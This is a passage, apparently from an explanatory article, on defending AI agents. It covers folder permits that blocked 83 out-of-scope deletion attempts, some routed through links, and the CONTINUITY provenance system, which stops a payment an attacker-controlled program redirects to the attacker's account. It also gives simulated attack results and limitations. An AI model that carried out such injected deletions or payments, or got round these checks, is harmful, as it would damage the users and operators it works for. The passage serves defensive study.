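The permit limited the damage. The agents tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder, and the software blocked every attempt. In 34 of these, the path appeared to be inside the folder but went through a link that led outside it. Simply comparing folder names would have allowed all 34, so the software had to follow the link before deciding. Limits like this work even when the model has been completely fooled, but they can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one an attacker requested. An operator can narrow the permit to a single file, but an agent needs some permissions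 to be useful.

Tracking where information came from can catch some harmful actions that a permit would allow. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment to a merchant. One program approves the payment under the merchant's short name, and another converts that name into a bank account number. An attacker who controls the second program can make it substitute the attacker's account number and sign the result. A permit would still allow the payment, because the signature is valid, the payment tool is allowed and the amount is correct.

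CONTINUITY is a system that attaches signed evidence to each important part of an action, such as the destination and the amount. The evidence records where each value came from and who was allowed to change it. In the payment example, the last program before the bank requires a signed entry from a trusted directory that links this merchant to this account. The attacker can't produce that entry, so the payment fails.

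Zheng and Yang simulated 2,560 attacks on their full system, and none caused a harmful action. Of the versions that lacked some of the protections, the best let 65.6% of attacks through. The full system also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred 200 ambiguous tasks for a separate decision. Checking a typical action took about seven milliseconds. The researchers generated the attacks from their own list of 32 kinds of fault, so the results show that the checks work together as intended but don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

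CONTINUITY also checks, at the moment of the action, that the permission hasn't been revoked or already used. An operator who discovers a bad instruction mid-session can therefore stop the next payment by revoking the permission, without restarting the agent. The repeated checks in MITRE's draft wouldn't help here, because they look for unapproved programs and connections, and the agent would be using its normal payment tool.

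All of this depends on whoever grants the original permission. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that if an attacker controls a key that can start a task, the system will correctly carry the attacker's permission to the bank. They also don't try to prove that the directory is accurate or that the user asked for the right thing. An organisation could require two people to sign any permission for large payments, which would stop one dishonest employee or one stolen key but not a mistake that both people approve.
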